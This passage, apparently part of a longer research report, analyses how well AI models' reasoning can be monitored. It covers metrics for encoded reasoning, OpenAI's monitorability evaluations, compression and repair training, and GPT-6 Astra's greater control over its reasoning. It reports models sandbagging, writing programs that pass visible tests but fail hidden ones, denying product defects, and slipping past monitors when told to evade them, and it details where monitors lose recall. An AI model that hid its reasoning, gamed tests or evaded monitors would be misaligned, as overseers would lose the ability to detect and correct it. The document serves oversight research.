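"Best" means the best that this kind of reader could do. Usable information is never negative, because a reader can always ignore a text.

The method involves four roles. A sender writes the text, and a receiver knows how to decode it. A sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. An auditor sets both readers a task with known answers and scores them. When the worry is about a model's own reasoning, the model is both sender and receiver, because it writes the reasoning and then uses it. The auditor gives each reader the task with and without the reasoning, and tells them to answer immediately so that they can't solve it afresh. Then:

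gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

normalised gap = gap / receiver's usable information

Suppose the reasoning raises the receiver's score from 40% to 80% and the sentinel's from 40% to 60%. The receiver's usable information is 40 points and the sentinel's is 20, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 0.5, which means the sentinel misses half of the benefit that the receiver gets from the reasoning.

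The prisoners' letters are a special case. If the task is to say whether a letter hides a message, both readers would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The receiver is always right, so its usable information is 50 points. The warden, as sentinel, is right 60% of the time, so its usable information is 10 points. The normalised gap is (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.8, which equals 1 − D.

### A ceiling on the gap

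A company could claim that its model's reasoning has a gap of at most 10 points on 300 named tasks with a named sentinel. The 20-point gap in the example would refute this claim. If the four scores varied independently from task to task, the standard error would be about 5.4 points and the lower bound on the gap would be about 11 points, which is still above the claimed maximum.

A company may need more tasks to establish the claim for a well-behaved model, because the gap is calculated from four scores and each adds noise. If the sentinel reached 77% with the reasoning instead of 60%, the gap would be only 3 points, but its upper bound would be about 11.6 points. The company would then need roughly 450 tasks, or fewer if the two readers tend to fail on the same tasks.

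A ceiling set in points is safer than one set on the normalised gap. If reasoning helps the receiver by 2 points and the sentinel by 1, the normalised gap is again 0.5, although only one point separates them. The company should also require a minimum for the receiver's usable information, because reasoning that helps neither reader would otherwise pass with a gap of zero.

The gap measures lost recall only if the auditor chooses a suitable task. Suppose the task is to flag sabotage, and the score is recall at a 1% false positive rate. From an agent's actions alone, the receiver and the sentinel each catch 30% of bad cases. With the reasoning as well, the receiver catches 92% and the sentinel 80%, so the gap is 12 points. When a model has drifted into its own dialect, a tester has no plain-English original to compare against, so the receiver's result serves as the baseline. The 12 points then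 estimate how much recall the sentinel loses because it can't decode the text.

The same ceiling would leave recall uncertain if the score were accuracy, because accuracy, like balanced accuracy, can stay the same while recall falls. On a maths task, the gap would not measure recall at all.

Even a gap in recall needs a minimum recall alongside it, because the gap is also zero when both readers catch only 35% of bad cases. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) helps explain how this could happen. It distinguishes an ideal monitor, which knows the system perfectly, from a practical one built on approximations. Monitoring can succeed only if the reasoning carries information about the model's output beyond what the prompt provides. If it doesn't, even a reader who knows every code will learn little from it. A practical monitor can also miss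 sabotage written in plain English. Finally, the sentinel's recall applies to the company's monitor only if the company runs the same model with the same instructions and threshold.

### How the gap changed with encoding and with the sentinel

Anwar and colleagues varied the strength of encoding by encoding a growing share of the words in reasoning by Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The same model, reading the original text, was the receiver and stood in for a model that can decode. One sentinel was an equally capable copy, and the other was a version with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the gap in percentage points on school maths problems and on a task that requires tracking a coin through several flips.

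| Words encoded | Maths, equal sentinel | Maths, smaller sentinel | Coin flips, equal sentinel | Coin flips, smaller sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 5.2 | −2.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 | 9.7 | 17.5 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 | 48.3 | 40.1 |

The gap rose steadily with the share of encoded words. With the equal sentinel, it started near zero, and the normalised gap reached its maximum of 1 at full encoding.

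The gap was −19.1 because the smaller model had more to gain from the reasoning. It solved 15% of the maths problems on its own and 93% with the plain reasoning, while the receiver went from 32% to 91%. When a quarter of the words were in code, the smaller model's accuracy fell 17 points to 76%, but the gap was still negative. A company that used this sentinel with a ceiling of 5 points would pass the text. Anwar and colleagues warn mainly that a weak sentinel can suggest hidden content where none exists, but in their data it can also conceal an encoding.

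A sentinel's ability to decode has to be measured, because how much of the code it knows doesn't fully determine that ability. In another experiment, small models wrote reasoning about coin flips, encoded to different degrees, and each model served as both receiver and sentinel. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the most heavily encoded model was the receiver and an ordinary model was the sentinel, and about zero when the same model filled both roles. In two other pairings, the sentinel lacked the same number of code terms, but the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. Sentinels that had more time to think worked out the code more often, which narrowed the gap.

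Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a better paraphraser, rewarding it for closing the gap and penalising it for making the receiver's answers worse. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06, because the sentinel's usable information rose from about 4 points to 48 while the receiver's stayed at 51. A paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap left it at 0.91. This training is a promising way to avoid paraphrasers that leave the encoding in place, but it is unclear whether the paraphraser would work on a code it had not seen in training.

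The most realistic experiment used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that could write encoded reasoning about programming tasks. The readers had to recover a secret input from that reasoning. The table shows results for the versions with the two largest amounts of training.

| Sentinel | Less training: gap (points) | Less training: normalised | More training: gap (points) | More training: normalised |
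|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 4.7 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.3 | 0.21 | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 56.3 | 0.65 | 23.5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.7 | 0.55 | 8.2 | 0.35 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with training. At this last step, the normalised gap grew for three of the four sentinels, but the gap in points fell for all four. The receiver recovered the secret in only 24% of cases, down from 87%, so there was much less usable information. For GPT-5, the normalised gap rose to its maximum while the amount of hidden help more than halved, so a company that watched only the normalised gap would miss the fall.

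GPT-5 was also a worse sentinel than the older GPT-4.1, often because it returned an empty answer when given the encoded text. Anwar and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it less likely to process such text. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage because it is from the same model family as the receiver. For a company that uses GPT-5 as a monitor, an empty answer is still a missed case. The company might fix this by treating every empty answer as an alarm, but that wouldn't help if a monitor processed the text and failed to decode it.

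### Dependence on the task and the sentinel

The same text can have almost no gap on one task and a very large gap on another. Anwar and colleagues inserted remarks into some of the reasoning to indicate that the model knew it was being evaluated. They then encoded the words but left the numbers readable. On the maths problems, the gap was 0.7 points when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were enough. It was 44.8 points when the task was to spot the inserted remarks, and the sentinel's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, no better than guessing. The encoded reasoning would have stayed under a ceiling on the first task's gap, even though the sentinel could no longer detect remarks that clearly matter for monitoring.

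Choosing tasks that match the threat model reduces this problem but can't remove it. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message would produce no gap on any of them. They also prove that a message that is useless during an audit can become useful later, when the model sees something the auditor left out. Adding tasks always narrows the set of hidden messages that can escape detection, so the auditor should use several and try to reproduce the conditions of real use.

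Because the gap depends on how useful a message is for the task, it does not reflect some hidden content. A watermark that identifies the model's provider produces no gap on a maths task, which is reasonable. A message that affects behaviour only after the audit also produces no gap, which is a more serious omission. But a single hidden bit about whether to begin an attack could produce a large gap if the auditor asks about that attack.

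The choice of sentinel can make harmless text look steganographic. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which a number is a noisy clue to the answer to a yes-or-no question. A reader who applies a sensible cut-off is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a reader who always answers yes. That is a gap of 19 points, even though nobody has hidden anything. If a gap persists with several capable sentinels, hidden content becomes a more plausible explanation, but a positive gap alone can't show that the model intended to hide anything.

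Poor instructions can have the same effect as a poor sentinel, because the definition calls for the best score each reader could achieve, while the auditor measures only the score each one actually achieves. In the loan experiment described earlier, all six ways of hiding a fact, including the two that survived both paraphrasers, produced gaps of 27 to 52 points. But the 52-point gap was inflated because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries and got only 48% of decisions right. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, it got 65% right, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

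Errors in measuring the receiver are more dangerous because they can hide an encoding from the measurement. The receiver is the model under suspicion, and it might deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues reply that it would have to match the sentinel's performance to avoid an obvious anomaly, and that an auditor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. That seems a fair reply if the model doesn't know which sentinel to imitate, but their experiments don't test it. The researchers also introduced the encoding themselves, so the experiments show that the gap responds to known encodings, but not how well it would work on one that arose unnoticed in training.

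### Metrics for three faults in a model's reasoning

A small gap also doesn't show that a model used its reasoning to reach its answer. Suppose a model chooses an answer first and then writes a clear argument for it. The argument helps the receiver and the sentinel equally, so the gap is zero, but a monitor learns nothing from it about how the model chose the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) call this post-hoc rationalisation in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They look for it alongside encoded reasoning and for internalised reasoning, in which the model works out the answer in its activations while writing text unrelated to the problem.

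Their three metrics use no sentinel. Each one compares the probability that the model gives to its own answer after its original reasoning with the probability after some change:

- Necessity removes the reasoning.
- Paraphrasability rewords it.
- Substantivity replaces it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length.

If p is the original probability and q the probability after the change, let a = −log p and b = −log q. Necessity and substantivity are then:

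score = (b − a) / (a + b)

Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so that a higher value is healthier on every metric. Liu and colleagues expected the following pattern.

| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

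It is hard to set a ceiling using these scores because a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy. If paraphrasing lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 90%, the paraphrasability score is −0.83. A fall from 50% to 40% is slightly larger in percentage points but scores only −0.14. A company that set a limit of −0.5 would reject the first result and accept the second, although neither change necessarily alters the model's answer.

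To test whether the metrics detect real faults, Liu and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to show one known fault each. They trained another copy on ordinary reasoning as a healthy baseline. The tasks involved rearranging binary strings, calculating dates and finding the largest connected area in a grid. They chose these tasks because another small model solved fewer than 20% of the problems without reasoning and over 90% with it. They applied the metrics before training and at four checkpoints, and measured each change in standard deviations.

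Each metric detected the fault it was designed for. Necessity identified the post-hoc model and substantivity identified the internalised one, and both differences from the baseline grew during training. Paraphrasability identified the encoded model, but the signal weakened after the earlier checkpoints, particularly on the grid task. A developer who tested only the finished model might therefore have missed the encoding, so a claim based on this metric should specify checks throughout training.

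Other results fit the predictions less well. Substantivity should have been similar for the encoded and healthy models, but on the date task it still differed at the last checkpoint, so a developer could have mistaken the encoding for internalised reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the expected pattern might need longer training to appear. They also found it hard to induce encoded and internalised reasoning without lowering accuracy, which may account for some of the deviations.

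These faults were fairly easy to detect. The post-hoc model had the correct answer in its prompt, so removing its reasoning was unlikely to matter much. The internalised model had been trained to write irrelevant reasoning, and the substantivity test supplied text of the same kind. A fault that developed by itself in training might be partial or mixed with others. Changing a model's reasoning can also lower its confidence simply because the new text is unfamiliar. The comparison also assumes that the model had no faults to begin with.

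Liu and colleagues say the metrics take little enough compute to run while a model is in use, but paraphrasability seems much too noisy for judging individual cases. The encoded model's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048 across different paraphrasers and settings. In the clearest of these results, scores had a standard deviation of 0.058. If healthy reasoning averaged zero with the same spread, and both sets of scores followed bell curves, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would flag only about 7% of the encoded cases. Averaging over a few hundred cases would make the difference easy to see, so the metric is better suited to checking a model during development than to monitoring individual tasks.

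## OpenAI's monitorability scores and the effect of shorter reasoning

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations, spanning 24 test environments, that a developer can repeat throughout training to check how well its model's reasoning can be monitored. It concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that reinforcement learning had not made them noticeably harder to monitor. But the averages don't show that scores fell on some tasks the model could do with less reasoning.

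### Three kinds of test

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Melody Guan and other OpenAI researchers, describes the suite. Its intervention evaluations change something in the model's prompt or environment and test whether a monitor can find evidence of the change in the reasoning. For example, the tester takes a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and adds a hint that points to one answer. If the model then gives that answer much more often, the hint must be influencing it, and the reasoning should show this.

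Process evaluations use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions in advance. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. If the model finds a valid solution that the experts missed, the monitor's score may be unfairly low.

Outcome-property evaluations use a property of the output that the tester can check. In one, the model gets a programming task that it supposedly can't complete without cheating. If its program passes all the tests, the tester labels it as cheating, and the monitor has to predict that label from the reasoning. These labels can also be wrong, because a very capable model may find an honest solution.

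The outcome-property evaluations come closest to what a company wants from a monitor, since they test whether it catches misbehaviour. Other evaluations often test for harmless behaviour, such as using a hint or solving a maths problem. OpenAI says these evaluations will still work if models misbehave too rarely to supply many bad cases, but it doesn't know how well they predict failures in real use.

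### How g-mean² responds to a fall in recall

OpenAI's score, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless cases passed:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

The invented company's monitor has a recall of 0.92 at a false positive rate of 1%, so its g-mean² is 0.92 × 0.99, or 0.911. If paraphrase lowers recall by 12 points, to 0.80, and the false positive rate stays the same, g-mean² falls by 11.9 points, to 0.792.

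*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about g-mean², explains why OpenAI prefers the metric to F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 above 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, but only 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. Its g-mean² is 0.98 for both. Because g-mean² doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, it is useful when training changes a model's behaviour as well as its reasoning.

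Like balanced accuracy, g-mean² can stay the same while recall falls. In the blog post's example, a monitor with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate scores 0.64, and so does one with 64% recall and no false positives. A limit on how much g-mean² may fall therefore limits the loss of recall only if the false positive rate is fixed.

Intervention evaluations need a more complicated version of the score, because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 80 of 100 with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of the 80 answers, but nobody can tell which 60. OpenAI gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt:

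share due to the hint = (rate with hint − rate without) / rate with hint

adjusted recall = share of hinted answers flagged / share due to the hint, up to a maximum of 1

Here the share due to the hint is 0.75. If the monitor flags 45 of the 80 answers (0.5625), its adjusted recall is 0.75. The g-mean² score multiplies this by the geometric mean of the rates at which the monitor correctly does not flag an answer in two cases, when the model sees the hint but gives another answer and when there is no hint. If those rates are 95% and 98%, g-mean² is 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.98), or about 0.72.

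Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that the adjusted recall is an upper bound on the share of answers caused by the hint that the monitor flags. The upper bound assumes that as many flags as possible fell on those answers. They also derive a lower bound, which assumes that as many flags as possible fell on answers the model would have given anyway. With 45 flags, up to 20 could have fallen on such answers, which leaves 25 flags for the 60 answers caused by the hint, or 42%.

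| Hinted answers flagged, out of 80 | Unadjusted recall | Upper bound (adjusted recall) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 100% | 87% |
| 60 | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| 45 | 56% | 75% | 42% |

Because adjusted recall is capped at 100%, it can hide a large loss. Suppose the monitor flags 72 of 80 hinted answers from one version of a model and 60 of 80 from the next, and the hint affects both versions equally. Adjusted recall is 100% for both versions. The monitor's true recall on answers caused by the hint could have risen by up to 13 points or fallen by up to 33, and running more trials would not narrow that range. OpenAI could avoid the problem by choosing hints towards answers that the model almost never gives without a hint, because the highest and lowest possible values of true recall would then be nearly equal.

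The choice of bound can determine whether a score rises or falls. Fu and colleagues trained several models to make their reasoning easier to monitor, and scored them with a slightly simplified g-mean². For one small model, on logic questions with a suggested answer, the score rose by 12.5 points using the upper bound and fell by 6.2 points using the lower bound. OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026, so future results may include both bounds.

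### Monitors with and without the reasoning

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitoring a model's reasoning worked much better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. When the monitored model was o4-mini, extra thinking time also helped the monitor more if it could see the reasoning. Results were generally good, but OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, a task about whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

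Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. However, the smaller model uses more computation each time it runs and is slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was clearly off the trend.

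A developer can also get more reasoning to monitor by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. This improved monitorability, particularly when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer without the reasoning behind it, so the models' reasoning seems to have revealed more than their answers to the user.

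For reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracked two of its frontier training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might behave differently. (It later reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, according to a passage from the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.)

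### Why each task family needs its own ceiling

Average monitorability held steady during those two runs, but OpenAI's paper reports that on some tasks, such as GPQA questions with hints, reasoning became shorter and monitorability fell. This is expected if monitorability depends on the model needing to write its reasoning down. A hint supplies an answer, so the model can write less reasoning, and training that limits time or tokens rewards it for doing so.

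An average can hide this kind of loss, as it can hide a monitor's failures on paraphrased cases. If recall in one of the 24 environments fell from 90% to zero, the average would fall by less than 4 points, well within a 12-point ceiling. The company should therefore apply its ceiling to each family of tasks as well as to the average.

The task families should reflect how much the model needs its reasoning. The company could measure accuracy with and without reasoning, then group the tasks on which the model does nearly as well without it. It would have to repeat this for each new model, because a more capable model can do more tasks without written reasoning. Grouping by subject could miss the problem, since it would put hinted and unhinted science questions in the same family.

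Results for a single family are noisier, however, and noise can look like a real decline. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the score for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) appeared to drop in the later stages. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to OpenAI's decision to keep every test problem on which the intervention appeared to increase bad answers. By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so many of the apparent increases were due to chance, and in those cases the reasoning contained nothing for the monitor to find.

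For each problem, OpenAI splits the 30 runs with the intervention and the 30 without it. It uses 60% of each set to test whether the problem shows a real effect, which requires an increase of more than 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the score from the other 40%. If it used the same runs for both, some problems would pass because of lucky results, and their effects would look too large. OpenAI reports a score only if at least 10% of problems pass the test. On sandbagging, fewer than 10% passed from about step 600 onwards.

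When a family becomes impossible to measure in this way, the result neither establishes nor refutes the claim, so the company should stop making the claim for that family until it has suitable cases. It should also leave the family out of earlier averages before comparing them with later ones. Otherwise, the average can rise even though the monitor has not improved. For example, if three families have recalls of 90%, 85% and 50%, dropping the last raises the mean from 75% to 87.5%.

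### What compression removes

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a more direct test of shorter reasoning. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to give correct answers with less text. The training penalised length only on questions the model answered correctly on every attempt. After 200 training steps, its median reasoning length on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, had fallen from 881 tokens to 261.

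A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, the two proxies described earlier, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two ratings. The average score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Coverage alone fell further, from 3.67 to 3.24, so much of the drop came from missing steps. A better monitor couldn't read those steps, although it may be able to read terse notes.

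Average scores also understated how much the worst reasoning deteriorated. When the researchers counted only the lowest-scoring of four attempts at each question, the mean fell from 3.64 to 3.14. Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 44% on GPQA-Diamond and from 78% to 59% on AIME problems.

These ratings don't measure how much recall a monitor would lose. A fall of 0.31 on a 4-point scale might not reduce recall at all if the missing steps were routine algebra, but might reduce it a great deal if they included the reason for an attack. To measure the loss, the company would have to run its own monitor on known bad cases from both versions of the model.

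### Training a model to be easier to monitor

The researchers then tried to repair the compressed model with further training. The repair needs no examples labelled good or bad, and no monitor judges the reasoning. It rewards reasoning that helps to predict what the model does next:

1. For each prompt, the model writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output.
2. The model calculates how likely each output is after its own reasoning, and how likely it would be after the reasoning from each of the other attempts.
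3. An attempt earns more reward if its own reasoning makes its output more likely than the group's reasoning does on average.

In symbols:

reward = [log p(output after own reasoning) − log(average p over the group)] / output length

Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output. The training also caps the reward at the highest value among the least informative three-quarters of attempts, so the model gains little by improving reasoning that is already clear.

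The reward alone could encourage encoded reasoning, because a private code that perfectly predicted the output would earn as much as plain English. In terms of the steganographic gap, the reward measures how much information the receiver gets from the text, but not how much the sentinel gets. The researchers therefore also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. This discourages the model from giving old words new meanings, though it doesn't rule out a code the model had already learned.

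The table shows the average monitorability rating at each stage and, in brackets, the median length in tokens. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions. The repair used the looser of two limits on how much the model's outputs could change.

| Questions | Original | 100 steps of compression | 200 steps | 200 steps, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 (881) | 3.62 (367) | 3.48 (261) | 3.66 (384) |
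| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 (258) | 3.91 (115) | 3.87 (89) | 3.91 (119) |
| AIME | 3.87 (2,646) | 3.73 (1,583) | 3.63 (1,255) | 3.69 (1,637) |

The repair restored 56% of the lost rating on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, while keeping 73% to 82% of the reduction in length. The repair training used only GPQA questions, which may be why it helped most on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on AIME recovered only from 59% to 64%. The repair also did not reverse an increase in CoT controllability that came with compression.

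The model that had only 100 steps of compression scored about as well as the repaired model on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and slightly better on AIME, at almost the same length. A developer who stopped compressing halfway would have gotten similar results without any repair. The repair is more useful to someone who already has a heavily compressed model and can't go back to an earlier version.

The researchers also repaired two models that had learned to hide misbehaviour from a monitor. One wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The table gives averages across training runs and the g-mean² calculated from those averages.

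| Model | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Recall on cheating | False positive rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Repaired, with penalty | 27% | 49% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Repaired, without penalty | 11% | 21% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

The repair without the penalty on changed outputs has the highest g-mean², but the monitor then flags a fifth of the honest programs, and only a fifth of all the programs are correct. The researchers prefer the version with the penalty, and most companies probably would too.

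Much of the benefit came from the model cheating less. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programs to 17%, although the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. When the researchers gave the unrepaired model reasoning written by the repaired one, it produced correct programs 48% of the time, compared with 12% after its own reasoning. The repair had mainly taught the model to write different reasoning, which the unrepaired model could already turn into correct code.

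The other damaged model answered customers' questions and often denied known product defects. The repair lowered its denials from 56% to 25% of the cases with a defect, and raised the share of denials the monitor caught from 40% to 93%.

### Whether a repaired model meets its original ceiling

Suppose compression lowers the company's recall from 92% to 72%, a loss of 20 points when the most allowed is 12, and a later repair raises recall again. The compressed model still failed, and the company should have withdrawn its claim for as long as it used that model. The repaired model is a new system and needs to pass a new test, with the same ceiling on lost recall, monitor, threshold and limit on false positives, but fresh cases.

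The result could differ between task families. If the repair restored 56% of the lost recall, as it did for the ratings on GPQA-Diamond, recall would rise to about 83%. The remaining loss of 9 points would be under the ceiling, and would pass if its upper bound was too. If the repair restored only 24%, as it did on AIME, recall would be about 77%, and the loss of 15 points would still fail. The company could then make its claim only for the families that passed.

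The repaired model's recall has to be compared with the original 92%. If the company compared it with the compressed model's recall, almost any repair would count as a success. Resetting the baseline for each new model would also let losses build up. Three successive versions could each lose 10 points, staying within a 12-point ceiling, and take recall from 92% to 62%. Published results make it harder to change the baseline unnoticed. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI will include monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and that it has added them to several older cards.

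Sometimes there is no usable baseline. Before it was damaged, the customer-service model denied a defect in only 0.7% of relevant cases, and the monitor caught none of those denials. The repaired model's recall is 93%, but calling this an improvement on the original would be misleading, because the original hardly ever lied. In such cases, a minimum recall and a maximum expected number of undetected failures are more informative than a maximum performance loss.

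Repair also makes the paired test harder to run, because the repaired model writes new reasoning and misbehaves on different tasks. The company can pair the prompts but not the bad cases, and the failures that remain may be unusually easy or hard to detect. It would also need over 1,100 attempts to collect 300 cheating programs from the repaired coding model, compared with about 350 from the unrepaired one. Several repairs may also be necessary, since recall varied considerably among the five training runs behind the 37% average.

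A repair may also help one monitor much more than another. Fu and colleagues trained the open model Mistral Small 3.2 with rewards that depended on another model's judgement of its reasoning. When three monitors read the same new transcripts, the simplified g-mean² rose by 31 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 20 with Qwen3-32B and 9 with Llama 3.3. If the company uses Llama 3.3 as its monitor, the 31-point gain has no bearing on its ceiling.

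Finally, *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the improvement from a repair survives further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. A company that repairs a model and then resumes compressing the model's reasoning could lose the same recall again, so it should repeat the test on the version it releases.

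## Models that can alter their own reasoning: GPT-6 Astra and the UK tests

A model could hide a plan from a monitor by leaving it out of its reasoning. In early 2026, leading models could rarely control their reasoning text even when asked to, which gave developers some reason to trust that text. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control its reasoning much more often. When OpenAI told two of its models to underperform on a test and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading their reasoning caught almost every case from the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% from Astra.

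### What CoT-Control measures

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning text. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring it. Each task combines a problem from one of five existing benchmarks, such as GPQA or MMLU-Pro, with one instruction about the reasoning. The instruction might be to write only in lowercase, to avoid certain keywords, or to add a given word to every sentence. The model's score is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

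OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then kept doing so. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Scores fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. One small open model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten over that training.

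The 15.4% maximum applies to particular models under ordinary instructions, and could differ for other models or prompts. Scores rose slightly when OpenAI told the models that someone was monitoring them. An automated search for better prompts raised scores further on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but much less on new kinds.

### Why controllability is only a proxy for evasion

CoT-Control involves no monitor and no misbehaviour. A model that writes "i'll delete the log so that nobody notices" has followed the lowercase instruction, but any decent monitor would catch it. A model that cannot keep to lowercase could still get past a monitor of its reasoning by deleting the log without writing any reasoning.

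OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would check whether models that pursue bad goals of their own accord can control their reasoning to evade a monitor. CoT-Control instead checks whether models can follow a user's instructions, and only a few kinds of them. OpenAI also warns that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, which could decline for other reasons.

A low score is somewhat reassuring, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning on request probably can't keep a plan out either. A high score shows that the model has one less obstacle to evading a monitor. Measuring how much recall a monitor has lost requires running it on examples of bad behavior.

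### How much changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on reasoning of similar length, because length strongly affects the score and a model that merely writes less would otherwise appear to have more control. For example, if a model has a 99% chance of complying in each sentence, independently of the others, it will comply throughout 10 sentences 90% of the time, but throughout 200 sentences only 13% of the time.

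On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared on all three question sets OpenAI used and for all eight types of instruction. These figures can't be compared directly with the 15.4% from March because they cover only question answering and one range of lengths.

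The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included the results in the system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths solved without written reasoning, UK AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

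The last row shows how hard a problem the model can solve half the time when it has to answer immediately. Difficulty is measured by how many minutes the problem would take a person. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data. UK AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

### Monitorability when nobody asks the model to hide anything

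OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra without giving it any incentive to evade, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The score, g-mean², combines recall with the share of harmless cases the monitor passed. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. It also scored lower when it read the reasoning and actions together, but higher when it read only the actions.

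Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of reasoning that were equal in length. Astra remained harder to monitor in two others, which covered destructive actions and health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those two, the testers' change to the task influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

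Comparing equal lengths helps to explain the decline, but it would understate the loss for a company that uses the model, because Astra writes less at a given effort setting and the company's monitor has to work with whatever Astra writes. When OpenAI compared the models at medium effort without matching lengths, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

The better results from actions alone reflect a real improvement in two environments, where Astra more often stated in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, the score rose because Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at concealing a leak of confidential figures, and a more skilful successor could easily reverse that gain.

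### Recall with and without an instruction to evade

In a second group of tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave and sometimes also to evade a monitor. The table gives the share of cases that each monitor caught.

| Misbehaviour | Monitor | Not told to evade | Told to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits system | Reads reasoning only | 100% | Well below 100% |
| Attacking an off-limits system | Reads reasoning and actions | 100% | 100% |
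| Underperforming on coding tasks | First layer of OpenAI's live monitoring | Under 50% | 2.1% |
| Underperforming on questions about dangerous knowledge | First layer of OpenAI's live monitoring | Near 0% | Near 0% |

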